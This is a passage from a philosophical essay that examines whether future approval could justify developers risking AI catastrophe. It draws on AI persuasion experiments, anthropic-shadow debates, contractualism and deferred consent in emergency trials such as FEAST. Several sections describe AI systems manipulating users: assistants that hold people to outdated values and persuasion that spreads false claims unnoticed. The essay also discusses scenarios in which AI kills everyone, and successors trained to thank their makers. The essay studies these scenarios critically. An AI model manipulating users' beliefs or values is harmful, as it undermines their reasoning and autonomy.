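Here *w* is how quickly the user learns from the surroundings, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. At the simulation's default settings, *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If *α* rises to 0.5, the lag is six times as long as without an assistant. In one run with *α* at 0.5, a sudden large change in conditions left people stuck with badly outdated values, and they kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them.

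People in this position might go on approving of AI for generations because their assistants kept bringing them back to the values they had when AI arrived. But Tomašev and colleagues build this effect into their model, so we can't learn from the simulation whether real assistants have it or how strong it is. They also assume that each set of conditions has a set of values that fits it best, which is debatable for moral values.

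### How far conversations with AI change people's views

Experiments can measure some of this influence directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. A much smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), asked people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were before and after discussing them with a chatbot. The political studies measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the moral study used a nine-point scale.

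| Experiment | Participants | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | About 9 to 12 points for the leading models | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (politics) | 4,055, of whom 2,782 answered again | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Teng and colleagues, 2026 (making people more lenient) | 53, of whom 47 answered again | Average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 | 6.8 after two weeks |

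In the 2026 political study, participants typically exchanged messages for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was human. AI shifted their views 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Among people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

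AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. In the 2025 study, the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

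It is hard to say whether this kind of persuasion bypasses people's reasoning in Chwang's sense. The participants responded to arguments and evidence, as people normally do when they reason, but they had little chance to check dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour. If people in 2100 based their approval of AI on conversations like these, they might reason well and still be badly wrong about what the developers knew or what the alternatives were.

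The results from Hong Kong are suggestive but weaker. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated an act as very immoral, and for strictness when they had rated it as only slightly immoral. Among the 26 people in the analysis of stricter judgements, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. But extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, even without persuasion. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed flat on average, but they started near the middle of the scale, where upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but they infer this from similar ratings of the two chatbots' likeability and persuasiveness, which is indirect evidence at best.

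These experiments show that AI can change many people's opinions in one conversation, but they only weakly support the worry about whole generations. In the study with the longest follow-up, about 86% of the effect on political views disappeared within 5 to 10 months. The same project found that AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade people, and nobody asked participants whether they approved of AI or of the risks its developers were taking.

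On the other hand, each of these effects came from one or a few short conversations, whereas someone growing up with an AI tutor and assistant would have thousands. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. The participants were also adults, many of whom already had opinions about the issues and could drift back to them as the effects wore off. A child who grew up in a society run by AI would have no earlier opinion of it to go back to.

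## If the gamble fails, no one is left to object

Someone could at least ask a child who grew up in a society run by AI what she thought of the people who built the AI. If AI kills everyone, no one will be left to ask or answer that question.

Let *p* again be the chance that AI kills everyone, but let *a* now be the share of people who approve if it goes well. Leave aside, for the moment, any outcomes in between. Anyone who carries out a survey afterwards will find that a share *a* of people approve, whatever *p* was, because a survey can only take place if the gamble succeeded. Before the act, the chance that a given person will both survive and approve is at most:

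*a* × (1 − *p*)

This is a maximum because they might die of something else first or never consider the question. The table assumes that 95% of survivors approve and leaves out other causes of death.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Approval in a later survey | Chance that a given person lives to approve | Chance that they live to object | Chance that AI kills them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
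| 20% | 95% | 76% | 4% | 20% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% |

The survey result is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish a fairly safe gamble from a nearly suicidal one. Counting objections would be misleading, because the more dangerous the gamble, the fewer people will probably live to object (the survivorship asymmetry). Priebe and colleagues knew how many psychiatric patients they had failed to reach, but the records after a successful gamble would have no such gap, because AI would have killed nobody.

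In reality, *a* might depend on *p*. Many survivors would be appalled to learn that the developers had taken a 90% risk with their lives. But Altman and Bostrom's narrator both predict gladness, and how glad people are to live in a good world might hardly depend on how likely that world once was.

### Lightning and extinction

In his 1986 book, Van De Veer objected that nobody can count on a person living long enough to consent. Lightning or a car might strike them first. He thought it odd that such accidents should determine whether an interference was permissible. Doctors who run emergency trials routinely face this problem, since some of their patients die before anyone can ask for their consent.

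Chwang replies that, on the evidential way of speaking, a later accident makes no difference. If you drag a man off a rotten footbridge and lightning kills him before he can thank you, you did nothing wrong, because you had every reason to expect his consent.

This reply is convincing about the bridge. When applied to AI, however, it makes permission depend on *p*, because a developer can't reasonably be more confident of anyone's consent than *a* × (1 − *p*). Suppose we require only 90% confidence, which would not be enough for a surgeon. If 95% of survivors would approve, *p* can be no higher than about 5%. At the 10% minimum that Hubinger and Nanda gave, confidence would be 85.5%, too low for the developers to have permission.

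A defender might say that the developers need only expect that people will consent if things go well, which is all that premise 1 claims. *p* then drops out, and every row of the table passes. But by that standard, a doctor may keep secretly injecting sleeping strangers with a drug that kills nine in ten of them and gives the tenth fifty extra years of good health, as long as 95% of those who wake up are delighted. Nobody would accept that, so the expectation has to account for the people who don't wake up.

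AI also differs from lightning because the act that needs consent is what kills the people who might have given it. The rescuer doesn't cause the lightning, so we can sensibly ask what the man from the footbridge would have said if it had missed him, and he would have said thank you. If we imagine the people killed by AI alive and approving, we are imagining that the gamble succeeded. If we instead keep the failure fixed and imagine that the dead could tell us what they thought of it, nearly all of them would presumably object. A few might not, such as someone who was dying anyway and thought the chance of a cure justified the risk. So it seems more accurate to count the last column of the table as refusals than as missing answers. At a 20% risk, that makes 76% for the gamble and 24% against.

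On the factual reading, future people must actually give their consent. The developers would therefore have acted permissibly if AI went well and impermissibly if it killed everyone, and nobody could know which until it was too late to do anything about it.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Only a successful gamble leaves anyone to judge it, so the only people who could approve of it are those who survived the arrival of transformative AI. They might argue that the risk can't have been as high as everyone feared, since they are still here. Whether they are right is a separate question, and their evidence on it might be distorted, because they can look back only on a history in which humanity survived.

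The 95% approval in the table is no evidence about *p*, since it is the same in every row. But the fact that there is anyone to survey does seem to be evidence. Suppose that before AI arrived, people thought *p* was equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Survival had a 99% chance in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, the probability that *p* was 50% is now:

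0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.99) ≈ 34%

Their overall estimate of the risk falls from 25.5% to about 17%. If developers had instead released five models in turn, each with the same unknown risk, surviving all five would lower the probability that the risk was 50% per release to about 3%.

Some researchers dispute this kind of updating. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that could have wiped us out occur, because we can only find the ones we survived. They mainly discuss natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. In their simplest example, an enormous eruption had a 50% chance of happening during some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it if it did.

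We can picture this as a hundred planets like Earth. Fifty have an eruption, and people survive on only five of those. The other fifty keep their inhabitants. Of the 55 planets that are still inhabited, five, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate the true chance, 50%, by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to cause extinction, we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on the historical record.

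The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders were safe because the Earth had survived about 4.5 billion years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival should give us no comfort, because we could not have observed anything else. By the same reasoning, people in 2100 couldn't use their own survival to show that AI had been fairly safe.

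Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. Someone who knew that the chance of an eruption was 50% should expect to find few past eruptions, but it doesn't follow that someone who finds few should suspect that the chance was 50%. Inhabitants are more likely to survive on planets where eruptions are rare, so being alive is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence exactly cancels the undercount, and a long enough record can be taken at face value.

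Thomas makes the point with two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no danger. Jill could have watched life on Earth die out. When she sees that it hasn't, she reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are unlikely. Jack knows everything she knows about Earth's history. He couldn't have seen life on Earth die out, but Thomas argues that this is irrelevant, because what Jack should believe depends on the evidence he has, not on what other evidence he could have had.

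Thomas also explains why the opposite view is tempting. If you fish with a net that has six-inch holes and catch only long fish, you learn nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. But if you know that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes suggests that there are no small ones. Thomas thinks our survival is like the second net, because it limits what we could have found but is also informative itself.

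*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests the idea with Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive and have to play again. Surviving is evidence that you hold the safer gun, so you should keep it. A player who plans to keep the same gun will survive both rounds about half the time, while one who plans to switch will survive about once in a thousand. The essay's author is very uncertain about the wider debate, and grants that the anthropic shadow could appear if there are many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history, though the author finds that choice of comparison arbitrary.

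The critics seem right, at least about the calculation for AI, which has the same form as the choice between the guns. Survivors could therefore reasonably believe that the risk had been smaller than people feared. But a developer who starts from the same even odds doesn't yet have the evidence of survival, so she has to use 25.5%. She can predict that survivors would lower the figure to 17%, but there is only a 74.5% chance that anyone will survive to do so.

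### Disasters that leave someone behind

The asymmetry is complete only if everyone dies. People could still object in other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship or a world in which AI systems keep a few people alive with no say over their future.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI goes well, a 20% chance of a lasting disaster that people survive, and a 10% chance of extinction. Suppose also that 95% of people would approve after success but only 5% after the disaster. Before the act, the approval we should expect if anyone survives to answer is (0.7 × 95% + 0.2 × 5%) ÷ 0.9, or 75%. A defender who quotes the 95% has left out the disaster as well as the extinction. In this respect, the argument from future approval is easier to test against a dictatorship than against extinction, because people living under a dictatorship can still be asked. Their answers might be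 unreliable, though, since they could come to prefer what they still had, as Elster's fox did, or be too frightened to say what they thought.

If humanity went extinct, the AI systems that replaced us could still judge the gamble, and they might be glad that someone had built them. A few prominent people in the field are relaxed about this prospect. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who told an audience to imagine that AIs "kill us all" and asked, "is it so bad?" They also quote a New York Times report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life.

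Yudkowsky and Soares care about what happens to minds unlike ours, and they think humanity should build superintelligence one day. They object to rushing because the resulting AI might not be conscious. Even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other happy minds. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI with no feelings burns everyone for fuel, then covers galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

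If they are right about consciousness, an AI system could give a moving speech thanking its creators without being glad about anything. This part of their case is uncertain, because nobody knows which AI systems would be conscious. But even conscious, sincerely grateful successors couldn't give the consent that the argument needs. A man who inherits a fortune because someone murdered his aunt may be grateful to the murderer, but he can't waive his aunt's complaint.

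If the successors' approval counted as consent, developers could have consent even when *p* was 100%, as long as they built something that would thank them. They could also train it to thank them, but its thanks would then be as circular as the gratitude of the patient whose psychiatrist gave her new beliefs. Someone might still welcome such successors because their lives would be so good. That is the utilitarian view Hendrycks warns about, and it depends on how much well-being there would be, whether or not anyone approved.

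However, if people gradually changed themselves into something more like machines, chose each step, and remembered being human, they would be survivors of the gamble. Their opinion would count as much as any other survivor's.

### People who die waiting

A defender of speed can make the same argument against delay. If governments hold AI back until 2070, a woman who dies in 2055 of a disease that AI would have cured won't be there in 2100 to say that it was wrong to wait. Bostrom weighs deaths like hers against the risk of catastrophe in his 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

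The same arithmetic applies to delay. If a share *m* of the people alive today die because of the delay, and a share *a* of the others approve of it, the chance that a given person lives to approve of waiting is at most *a* × (1 − *m*). People who defend caution by predicting that a safer world will be grateful for it therefore make the same mistake as their opponents, because they leave out the people who would die from the delay.

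But the two kinds of death are distributed differently. If *m* is 20%, a fifth of people will certainly die, and the rest will survive to count the dead and speak for them. If *p* is 20%, there is a four-in-five chance that everyone survives and a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. The average number of deaths is the same, but a delay always leaves someone who can hold the decision-makers to account.

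A delay is also easier to correct than a failed gamble. The woman may know for years that she is ill, and can tell her government to allow AI sooner. If enough people agree, the government can end the delay, though perhaps too late for her. Many people are also objecting to the risks of AI in advance, and developers could still listen to them, but nobody can reverse the decision after the gamble fails.

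Many people would add that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. This probably gives the risk of catastrophe some extra weight, but less than it first seems to. A government that bans a cure does more than fail to provide it, and a patient might reasonably say that the government blocked her rescue. But AI is not yet a cure, and it is easier to defend stopping a rescue attempt that could kill every bystander.

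### Complaints that nobody can make

Someone who murders a sleeping hermit wrongs him, even if nobody ever finds out and the hermit can't complain afterwards. The same goes for everyone AI might kill. The asymmetry affects which complaints people will hear, but not how many people have something to complain about. To count those people before we know what will happen, we need a way to compare complaints across possible outcomes.

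Contractualists have worked on this problem in detail. In T. M. Scanlon's version of the theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find out whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we ask how badly it would affect them and compare their complaint with those other individuals would have about the alternatives. We don't add complaints together, because Scanlon wanted to stop small benefits to many people from outweighing a terrible loss to one.

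Contractualists disagree about how to judge people's complaints when the loss is only a risk. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, sets out two main views. On the *ex ante* view, complaints are based on people's prospects before the event, so a small chance of harm gives them only a small complaint. On the *ex post* view, complaints are based on what the outcome does to them.

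Suikkanen uses an example from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can find the mine, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. The injury from the mine would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. On the *ex ante* view, each labourer has a 1% chance of that injury, so their complaint is only a tenth as strong as yours and you may stay in bed. On the *ex post* view, one of them will be badly hurt, and that person's complaint is ten times as strong as yours, so you have to go out and find the mine.

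Most people will prefer the *ex post* answer here, but Johann Frick has an example that favours the *ex ante* view. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The second seems better, and any parent could reasonably choose it for their own child. But about a thousand children would die if we used it, and on the *ex post* view a complaint about death outweighs a complaint about a paralysed leg, so we would have to choose the first vaccine.

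AI differs from both examples because the outcomes are all or nothing. One labourer is certain to hit the mine, and about a thousand children are almost certain to die of the virus, but AI might kill nobody. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025), a philanthropist called Arthur must choose between treating ten patients who will otherwise die and paying for research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all of them, and the research would halve that risk. On average, the research would save 50 lives, compared with ten from treating the patients.

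Curran argues that Arthur should nevertheless treat the patients. If each citizen faced a separate risk, Arthur could tell the ten patients that saving them would mean about 50 other people would die. He can't say this about an all-or-nothing catastrophe, because either nobody dies or 100 million people do. All 100 million have a complaint about dying, but Curran discounts each complaint by 99.99995%, because the research changes each person's chance of death by only five in ten million.

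*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) describes *ex post* contractualism as counting the full harm, however unlikely, rather than discounting complaints in this way. On that reading, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would give everyone alive the full complaint of someone who dies. This seems too strict, because many ordinary activities, such as flying, carry a small risk of killing someone.

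Zameska makes a different distinction, between people we know exist and people who may not. In Zameska's example, you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person in front of you or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The chance of killing a person is the same. Zameska argues that you should destroy the box. If you fire the gun and the box turns out to be empty, you have risked a real person's life for the sake of nobody, and you can't justify that to them. This suggests that the complaints of people alive today should carry more weight than the interests of people who might exist only if the gamble succeeds. But Zameska's example concerns someone who may already exist, and future people might need separate treatment.

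On none of these views does survivors' approval cancel the complaints of people who die in the other outcome. But deaths from delay also matter on these views, and a strict *ex ante* contractualist might even side with the developers. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of curing a dying woman and a 10% chance of killing everyone. A delay would take away her 50% chance of living, while the gamble would give a healthy person a 10% chance of dying. If we compare complaints only one pair at a time, hers is stronger, even though billions of people have the weaker one.

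Many contractualists would avoid this result by allowing some complaints to add up, as long as each is serious enough compared with the complaint on the other side. Under a test that Curran adapts from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, a complaint is serious enough if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm, even to save someone else from the larger one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across the road, and crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him. He has to cross, so tiny risks of death can't add up to outweigh a large one. That is why the 100 million complaints don't outweigh those of Arthur's ten patients.

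A 10% risk isn't tiny. Most people would think Harry could refuse to cross a road to save a child if he had a one in ten chance of being killed. The billions of complaints about the gamble would therefore pass Curran's test and could count together against the dying woman's complaint.

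## How emergency medicine treats people who die before they can be asked

Chwang thinks that later consent could justify medical research in emergencies, when there is no time to ask. Such research is the closest thing to an established practice that supports premise 2 of the argument from future approval. Researchers regularly enter unconscious or critically ill people into trials and ask them or their relatives for consent later, but some patients die before they can be asked. We can therefore check whether later consent is what permits these trials, and what researchers do about the patients who die.

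### Deferred consent

Researchers call this practice deferred consent. The details vary, but the usual steps are:

1. An independent ethics committee approves the trial, including the plan to enrol patients without asking them.
2. When an eligible patient arrives, doctors immediately give one of the treatments in the trial, chosen at random.
3. Once the patient is stable, a researcher explains the trial and asks for consent. A relative can answer as a proxy for a patient who can't.
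4. If the answer is no, the patient leaves the trial, and in some countries the researchers must destroy the data.

British law has allowed emergency trials to enrol adults without prior consent since 2006 and children since 2008, as Gamble, Nadel and colleagues (2012) explain in *What Parents of Children Who Have Received Emergency Care Think*. The treatment and the trial must both be urgent, getting consent beforehand must be impractical, and an ethics committee must have approved the procedure. The Health Research Authority's *Research in emergency settings*, last updated in September 2024, describes the same kind of emergency.

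By the third step, the treatment is often over. In *‘The Words Will Pass with the Blowing Wind’*, Molyneux, Njue and colleagues (2013) report the criticism that nobody can consent to an intervention they have already had, so deferred consent is only permission to stay in the study. This criticism seems right. Chwang could reply that patients can also waive any complaint about having been enrolled, but researchers ask only for permission to continue the trial and use the data.

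If the patient dies before the third step, what happens next depends on the country and the trial. Dutch law waives consent, and researchers keep the data. In Switzerland, researchers can ask an ethics committee for a waiver. *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial* (Guinchard, Warpelin‐Decrausaz and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which waivers covered 134 of the 368 patients analysed, mostly because they had died early or doctors had withdrawn intensive care. In CATCH, a trial of catheters in British children's intensive care units, researchers asked many bereaved parents for consent and left out a child's data if they didn't get it.

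### The FEAST trial

The FEAST trial ran from 2009 to 2011 in six hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. It enrolled children with severe fever and signs of shock, a condition in which too little blood reaches the organs. In rich countries, the standard treatment for shock was a bolus, a large amount of fluid given quickly into a vein, although the evidence for it was weak. The researchers compared two kinds of bolus with no bolus. All the children received antibiotics and other supportive care.

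*Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* (Maitland, Molyneux and colleagues, 2011) describes the consent procedure. If the child was stable and the parents calm enough, staff asked for full written consent, which took 20 to 30 minutes. Otherwise they gave the parents a short explanation and asked for verbal agreement, or assent, which took two to five minutes. The suggested wording for assent mentioned "trying new treatments that we think will work better". Parents could refuse, so they had more say than patients whom doctors enrol without asking anyone. After assent, staff asked for full consent once the child had stabilised.

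The researchers expected more than 15% of the children to die, so they decided in advance what to do if a child died after assent but before full consent. They would keep the child's data and not ask the parents for consent. Maitland and colleagues gave three reasons:

- The parents had already assented and could ask for more information.
- Asking again might make them blame themselves for a death caused by the illness.
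- The trial teams and ethics committees were responsible for making sure the trial was in patients' interests, and the parents were not.

The last reason matters most here. If enrolling a child had been permissible only because the parents later consented, the researchers would have had to ask them, however painful that was.

*Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (2011) reports that, in the main comparison, 221 of the 2,097 children assigned a bolus died within 48 hours (10.5%), compared with 76 of the 1,044 who were not (7.3%). A bolus therefore raised the risk of death by about 45% (95% confidence interval 13% to 86%). The trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping recruitment early. At the lower death rate, about 68 fewer children in the bolus groups would have died. Nobody can tell which deaths those were, so the researchers could not honestly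 have assured any parent whose child died in those groups that the illness alone was to blame.

Many of the staff had expected the opposite. Molyneux and colleagues interviewed them before the trial stopped, and one said staff were already informally giving rapid fluids to some children outside it. What they saw on the ward may have encouraged them. *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* (Maitland, George and colleagues, 2013) reports that shock had resolved within an hour in 43% of the children in the bolus groups and 32% of the others. But even among the children whose shock had resolved, more of those in the bolus groups later died.

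### Leaving out the dead

Molyneux and colleagues report that, of the 3,170 children enrolled in the trial, 1,534 had parents who gave full consent beforehand and 1,501 had parents who gave assent first and full consent later. The other 135 children died when their parents had given only assent. They were 4% of those enrolled but probably accounted for about two-fifths of the deaths in the first 48 hours.

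Suppose the researchers had excluded these 135 patients for lack of full consent. The published consent figures aren't broken down by treatment, but we can see what difference the split would make. For simplicity, assume that all 135 were in the main comparison and died within 48 hours.

| How many of the 135 were in the bolus groups | Apparent deaths with a bolus | Apparent deaths without |
|---|---|---|
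| None excluded (the actual result) | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| 100, roughly their share of all deaths | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| 114 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| All 135 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

If 100 of the 135 had been in the bolus groups, the treatment would still look harmful, but the difference would shrink from 3.3 percentage points to 2.0. With 114, the difference would disappear. With all 135, the treatment would seem to save children's lives, even though it was killing them. That is unlikely, but the 114 needed to hide the harm is not very far from the 100 we would expect.

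Something similar happened in a Dutch intensive care trial. Jansen, Bakker and Kompanje compared the trial's results with and without the 59 patients who had no deferred consent, 39 of whom had died early (*Inability to obtain deferred consent due to early death in emergency research*, 2010). The treatment had a statistically significant effect among all 348 patients (*p* = 0.006), but not when the 59 were left out (*p* = 0.35).

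Missing data can also make a trial look deadlier than it was. In the Swiss trial, refusals could remove only survivors' data, because waivers covered patients who had died early. Guinchard and colleagues point out that destroying the refusers' data, as the law required, raised the recorded death rate among the remaining patients.

Measures of approval can be distorted in the same way. Although only 0.4% of FEAST parents who had assented or consented later withdrew their child, the families of 135 (8%) of the 1,636 children enrolled by assent were never asked for consent later. Molyneux and colleagues interviewed 34 parents of children in the trial and found them generally grateful for the care, but the researchers had deliberately left out parents whose children had died. They warn that those parents' views might have been very different. Since the interviews ended before the trial did, none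 of the parents interviewed knew that the boluses were raising the death rate.

Many parents knew little about the trial. Of 39 parents whom staff had asked to join, including five who refused, only seven clearly recalled what the research was about. One mother said that talking to her about it while her child was ill would have been like talking to the wind.

### What survivors and bereaved families say

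A few studies let us compare bereaved families with the families of survivors. For CATCH, we can combine figures from *Deferred Consent for Randomized Controlled Trials in Emergency Care Settings* (Harron, Woolfall and colleagues, 2015) and *A comprehensive systematic review of stakeholder attitudes* (Furyk, McBain-Rigg and colleagues, 2018). Gamble and colleagues surveyed British parents whose children had had meningitis or septicaemia about a proposed trial of two common fluids. For *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (2026), Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues wrote to people involved in INCEPTION, a Dutch trial for patients whose hearts had stopped. The trial tested a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs.

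| Study | Survivors or their families who answered | Bereaved families who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATCH | 1,042 of 1,147 (91%) | 119 of 151 (79%) | 86% of survivors' families and 78% of bereaved families consented |
| Gamble and colleagues | 49 of 157 (31%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 67% of survivors' families and 72% of bereaved families would accept enrolment without prior explanation |
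| Eussen and colleagues | 9 of 17 patients (53%) | 14 of 71 (20%) | 1 of the 9 patients and 2 of the 14 bereaved relatives objected |

Most of the bereaved relatives who answered were in favour, and in the meningitis survey bereaved parents were slightly more willing than the other parents. Eussen and colleagues had expected bereaved relatives to be more critical than survivors, but found no significant difference. Of their 32 respondents, who also included nine relatives of survivors, 26 approved of the procedure.

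We know least about the families who lost someone before anyone could ask. In the Dutch study, only eight of the 57 such families answered, mainly because the researchers had no contact details for many of the rest. Both of the bereaved objectors were among those eight. Two people are too few to establish a rate, but their objections show how little we can infer from the 81% approval about the other 49 families. In CATCH, staff often chose not to approach grieving parents, which was kind but probably made the consent rate look higher.

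People whose children survived may also misjudge what bereaved people want. Gamble and colleagues asked whether it would be better never to tell parents about the trial if their child died in it. Of the parents whose children had recovered, 57% said yes, while two-thirds of the bereaved parents disagreed. Only 18 bereaved parents answered, so the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06), but it is a reason not to assume that parents whose children survived can speak for those whose children died.

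Some people's approval depends on how things turned out. Furyk and colleagues found that some parents would support research without prior consent only if their own child did well. In the meningitis survey, one parent whose son had recovered wrote about a trial without the family's knowledge, "I would have sued anyone that moved if he had died".

According to the review *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, 90% of the patients and proxies surveyed in PAMPer, an American trial of plasma for badly injured patients, were glad to have been in the trial, but only 82% agreed with its general use of enrolment without consent. They answered before learning the results. The gap is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if it is easier to make people glad they were enrolled than to get them to endorse enrolment without consent.

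### The American exception

In the United States, researchers can sometimes enrol emergency patients without asking for consent at any stage. The rule is 21 CFR 50.24, whose current text appears in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, as *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. When the Food and Drug Administration created it in 1996, in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent*, it called this a "narrow exception". Maitland and colleagues summarise the main conditions:

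- The patient's life is in immediate danger.
- Existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- The emergency leaves no time to get consent from the patient or a proxy.
- The researchers could not do the research in any other way.
- The risks are reasonable in light of the benefits.
- The trial might directly benefit the patient.
- The researchers consult the community and disclose the trial's design and risks before it starts.

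An ethics committee has to approve the trial, and UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* adds that researchers must set up an independent committee to monitor the data.

The permission rests on these safeguards, not on expected later consent. Later approval is not enough to permit the research, because the exception would not apply if there had been plenty of time to ask patients first, even if nearly all the survivors would thank the researchers. It isn't necessary either, because enrolling patients in a trial that meets every condition is permissible even if most of them die before they can say anything.

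A defender could say that the conditions matter because patients would probably agree to research that met them. Australia comes close to making this explicit by allowing such research only if there is no obvious reason to think the patient would have refused, according to Maitland and colleagues. But that is hypothetical consent, and the rules still require a reasonable balance of risk and benefit.

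Community consultation isn't consent, and it often reaches few people. Furyk and colleagues describe a trial in children with prolonged seizures where only 5% of participants had heard of it through consultation or public announcements. But parents who did hear about the trial could opt their child out, and 158 did.

### Could AI development meet these conditions?

AI development isn't a clinical trial, and no law requires developers to meet these conditions. But if developers cite emergency research as a precedent, we can ask how well their case fits it.

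| Condition | Could AI development meet it? |
|---|---|
| Immediate danger to life | For people who are dying now, but not for most people |
| No satisfactory treatment | For many diseases, but healthy people don't need treatment |
| No time to ask | No. Billions of adults are conscious and able to answer |
| No other way to do it | Disputed. Slower development or narrower AI might bring many of the benefits |
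| Reasonable risks | Only if someone can show that the risk of catastrophe is low enough |
| Possible direct benefit | For many people alive now. Benefits to later generations don't count |
| Consultation and disclosure | Yes, if developers did it before taking the risk |
| Independent review and monitoring | Partly. Monitors could respond to warning signs, but not to extinction |

The clearest failure is the third. It is hard to get everyone's consent to AI because there are so many people and they disagree, not because they are unconscious. Being in a race with no time to ask wouldn't excuse developers either, because the urgency in emergency research comes from the patient's condition. A hospital couldn't skip consent just because a rival hospital was about to start the same trial.

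The requirement of direct benefit is almost as difficult to meet. A woman dying of cancer might gain enough from AI to justify a large risk to herself, but she is awake, so researchers would have to ask her. They also couldn't use her illness to justify giving a dangerous drug to healthy people in the waiting room. Those people might benefit from AI in other ways, but they would face the risk without being in an emergency.

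Developers could do much more to disclose their risk estimates, consult the public before training more dangerous systems, and give outsiders the power to stop them. Such monitoring could work for failures that leave most people alive. The FEAST committee could intervene because children entered the trial gradually, and 459 of the 3,600 planned places in the main comparison were still empty when recruitment stopped. If AI killed everyone, the monitors could not intervene because they would be dead too.

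## Approving the result and approving the risk

An ethics committee has to judge a trial before anyone knows how it will turn out. People who approve of a decision afterwards already know the result, so they can easily confuse how well things went with how sensible the decision was.

Howard's slot-machine case shows the difference between approving a result and approving the risk taken to get it. A father takes his daughter's modest college fund to the slot machines and comes home with four times as much. She can welcome the money and still think he should never have gambled it. Howard points out that people can accept things even when they consider them unjust, if they can't imagine anything better or if refusing would hurt them too much. To endorse the bet, the daughter would have to think her father was right to make it.

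Whether she should think so depends on the odds. Suppose the fund held $20,000, and her father had a one in five chance of quadrupling it and would otherwise lose it all. The bet would leave $16,000 on average, so it was a bad bet even though she now has $80,000. She could reasonably object even if the chance had been one in two. The average would then be $40,000, but the original $20,000 was going to pay for college, and the rest may matter much less to her. Healthy people could object to taking risks with AI for a similar reason, if keeping the lives they have matters more to them than any improvement they might gain.

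The father won his bet with the casino, but he probably lost Dworkin's wager that the child will later see the parent's wisdom.

A person can also endorse a decision that turned out badly. If another father had put the fund into government bonds and the government had unexpectedly defaulted, his daughter could wish she still had the money without thinking he had been foolish. The "approval" in premise 1 of the argument from future approval could mean being happy with the result, as the lucky daughter is, or judging the decision to have been reasonable, as the unlucky daughter does.

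### Gauguin's justification

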